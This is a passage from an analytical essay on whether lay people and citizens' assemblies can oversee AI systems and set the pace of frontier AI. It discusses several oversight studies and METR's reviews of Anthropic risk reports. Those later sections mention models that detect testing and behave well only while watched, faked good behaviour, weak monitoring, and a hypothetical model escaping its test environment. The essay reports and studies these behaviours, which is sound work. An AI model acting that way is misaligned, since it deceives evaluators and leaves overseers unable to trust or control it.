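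Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle help with all four conditions. For example, they cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training can get better at identifying them later. But training can't add a stop button to a system that lacks one. People can learn to notice when their attention drifts, though someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars will still find it hard to concentrate when nothing ever happens.

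An overseer's intentions also depend partly on the employer. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the AI system's rankings. If the only remedy is to invite candidates whose applications look weaker, she can't fully do both. An overseer may also leave a bad output alone because overruling it means writing a report. The log of overrides that Britain's data protection regulator expects could discourage overrides in this way. An employer could reduce this effect by also asking overseers to give reasons for a random sample of the outputs they accept.

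A briefing mostly improves epistemic access, and only part of it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish what an overseer knows about a system from what she can observe it doing. They add control over the system and timely intervention, which depends on the other three. A briefing can supply much of the knowledge, but the system's builders largely determine what she can observe.

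An overseer may also have far too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five AI agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read them, though she could answer the question herself with a list of presidents and a map.

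### Right answers from wrong methods

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

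This is a problem for the tests that compare an overseer's verdict with an answer key. Anyone who accepted the agent's output would be scored as correct, even though the same method could have given a badly wrong result with another group of flies.

A lay person could learn some checks on method in a few minutes. For example, to see whether an analysis of walking flies was on track, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn.

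But it would miss another error that worried him. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, but the graph still looks plausible. A specialist who has seen this happen could add a check for it to the briefing, but a lay overseer is unlikely to think of it herself.

### Does oversight protect people or excuse the system?

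Requiring human overseers could do harm if they often miss errors. Sterz and colleagues discuss an influential version of this argument by Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight in 2022. Green argues that lawmakers allow a flawed system because a person will watch over it. The person then follows its bad advice or overrules its good advice. Her presence keeps the system in use, so a policy meant to control flawed systems helps to legitimise them.

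Organisations often buy an AI system because they think people make too many mistakes, and then ask the same people to catch the system's mistakes.

A briefing could make this worse. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for failures that others shaped. A recruiter with a certificate is easy to blame in this way, because her employer can point out that it trained her. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and the certificate is at best evidence of epistemic access.

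Green proposes moving responsibility to institutions. An organisation that wants to use a system would need evidence that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so.

Others would repair oversight instead. Sterz and colleagues point out that the research is mixed and that human operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. They also describe a system that offers a set of answers with, say, a 95% probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, it goes through without human review. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate. This arrangement limits the harm a mistaken person can do, but nobody checks the single answers, including wrong ones given with high confidence.

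Passi and Singh assign most of the fixes to builders and deployers. They want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps that led to it. They want deployers to decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its passwords or order it to redo its work, and to give people paid time for checking. The proposals are sensible, but the fieldwork didn't test whether they help people catch more errors.

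The two positions overlap, since Green wants evidence on questions like whether a repair works. They differ more over what should happen when there is no evidence yet. With a hiring system, an agency could use seeded faults to find out whether a repair works before it relies on anyone's oversight, but it couldn't safely run the full test on a system whose worst failure could be a catastrophe.

### A citizens' assembly for frontier AI

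Citizens could also decide how fast AI companies may improve their models, as *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposes (Landemore and Tang, 2026). Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They published the essay eleven days after the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for AI to be improved more slowly, a call that the head of OpenAI backed within hours.

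Landemore and Tang think this agreement won't slow anyone down by itself, because each company fears that its rivals will race ahead, and the United States and China fear the same of each other. They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, and goes after a hare only if he doubts the others.

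Invented payoffs make the logic clearer. Suppose that keeping to a safe pace is worth 4 to a company if its rival does the same and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 in either case. If $p$ is the chance that the rival keeps to the pace, the company does better to keep to it when

$$4p > 3$$

or when $p$ is above 75%. Nobody has to force the company to slow down, but somebody has to convince it that its rival will.

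The argument depends on these payoffs. If racing against a slow rival were worth 5, because the winner would dominate the market, the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown that avoids disaster, but some companies and governments may disagree.

Convincing rival companies and governments requires verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the companies being evaluated engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

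To set a pace, members of an assembly would have to judge how much risk faster progress is worth. That is largely a question of values, and they have a much better claim to answer it than the companies do. If they also had to vouch that a company was keeping to the pace, they would need to know whether the evidence was sound.

Independence doesn't help with that. Suppose a company thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is keeping to the pace. An honest witness who can't tell whether the rival is cheating adds nothing, so the figure stays at 70% and the company races. Now suppose the witness confirms compliance 95% of the time when the rival complies and 10% of the time when it cheats. After a confirmation, the chance is

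$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10} \approx 96\%$$

and the company should slow down. The witness therefore needs resolution as well as honesty, and members would have to get nearly all of it from the evaluators.

### What an assembly should leave to others

Seven weeks earlier, the blogger Xiyue, in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), had argued for a narrower role. Xiyue supports using citizens' assemblies to state what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. But Xiyue considers them badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, because this needs speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the details could be dangerous. In an emergency, Xiyue thinks officials should act quickly within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.

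On this view, an assembly could help set a pace and later ask whether companies and regulators had kept to it. It would not decide whether a strange event in a data centre meant a company was losing control of a model.

This seems a better use of a few days' briefing, but the tasks are hard to keep apart. If a model escapes from its test environment and the company says nobody could have foreseen it, an assembly reviewing the company's conduct has to decide whether to believe the company, which is partly a technical question. Xiyue's argument also rests on how assemblies usually work, and more time could change what they can do. The Cambridge board of 1976 handled a technical safety question, though it had about five months and could hire its own consultants.

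### Approving a release at a stated risk

Both proposals fit a common division of labour, in which citizens choose the values and experts supply the facts. An invented example shows where this division fails. A citizens' panel forbids any model release that carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The developer's experts put the chance for their new model at 1 in 2,000, so the panel's rule allows the release.

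But the experts' figure assumes that their safety case is sound. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be 1 in 20. The overall risk is

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{2000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 0.3\%$$

or about 3 in 1,000, three times the panel's limit. Almost all of this comes from the chance that the experts are wrong. Somebody has to estimate that chance. The experts who wrote the case may be too sure of it, while the panel lacks the knowledge to find its mistakes.

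The panel's limit depends on facts too. Members may have pictured a single release when they chose 1 in 1,000. If companies make 20 such releases a year for ten years, each at the limit and independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Many people who accept the first figure would reject the second. They might also change their minds if they heard that a three-month delay would halve the risk, or that a less careful rival was about to release a similar model. An expert who mentions only one of these facts can change the panel's limit without saying anything false.

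In a briefing, lay people can follow the arithmetic about 200 releases, and an organiser can ask rival experts which facts should affect the limit. It is much harder to teach members in a few days how likely a safety case is to be wrong, since even specialists have trouble judging this.

### Where specialists run out of certainty

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a lay approver would have to judge. The company makes eight main claims about misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One is that undetected severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is "very unlikely". The company bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately hostile training, the way it trained the new models, and tests of how those models behave.

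These lines of evidence add less if they could all fail together, just as agreement among experts adds little if the experts follow one another. A model that detects when people are testing it, and behaves well because of the test, could weaken several of these lines at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report using an internal version that included unpublished material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would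 detect a higher risk.

They also saw examples that the public version left out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A citizens' panel that saw only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, however well it was briefed.

The review was relatively light and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get much deeper access. The company says evaluators need both independence and expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, for instance because a model fakes good behaviour. A panel chosen by lot could be independent, but a short briefing couldn't make its members experts.

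Deeper access didn't remove the uncertainty when METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the published version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

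An approver also has to decide before release, when some of the best evidence doesn't exist yet. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. Evidence from after the release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. In a separate review of the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for several weeks.

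Lay people could still have found some of the faults in that earlier report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model and counted one person's blank answer as a "no". Anyone with the original answers could have caught this by counting them. METR also objected that the sample was too small, an objection that Ugandan children learned to apply to medical claims. It takes much more knowledge to see, as METR did, that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

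Nobody can easily check whether the specialists are well calibrated either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. She therefore thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing".

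In October, METR concluded that the models were probably safe but that Anthropic had not shown that they were. An approver must then decide whether probable safety is enough or whether the developer has to demonstrate safety, and more expertise would not settle the question. A citizens' panel could reasonably make that choice before seeing any particular model.
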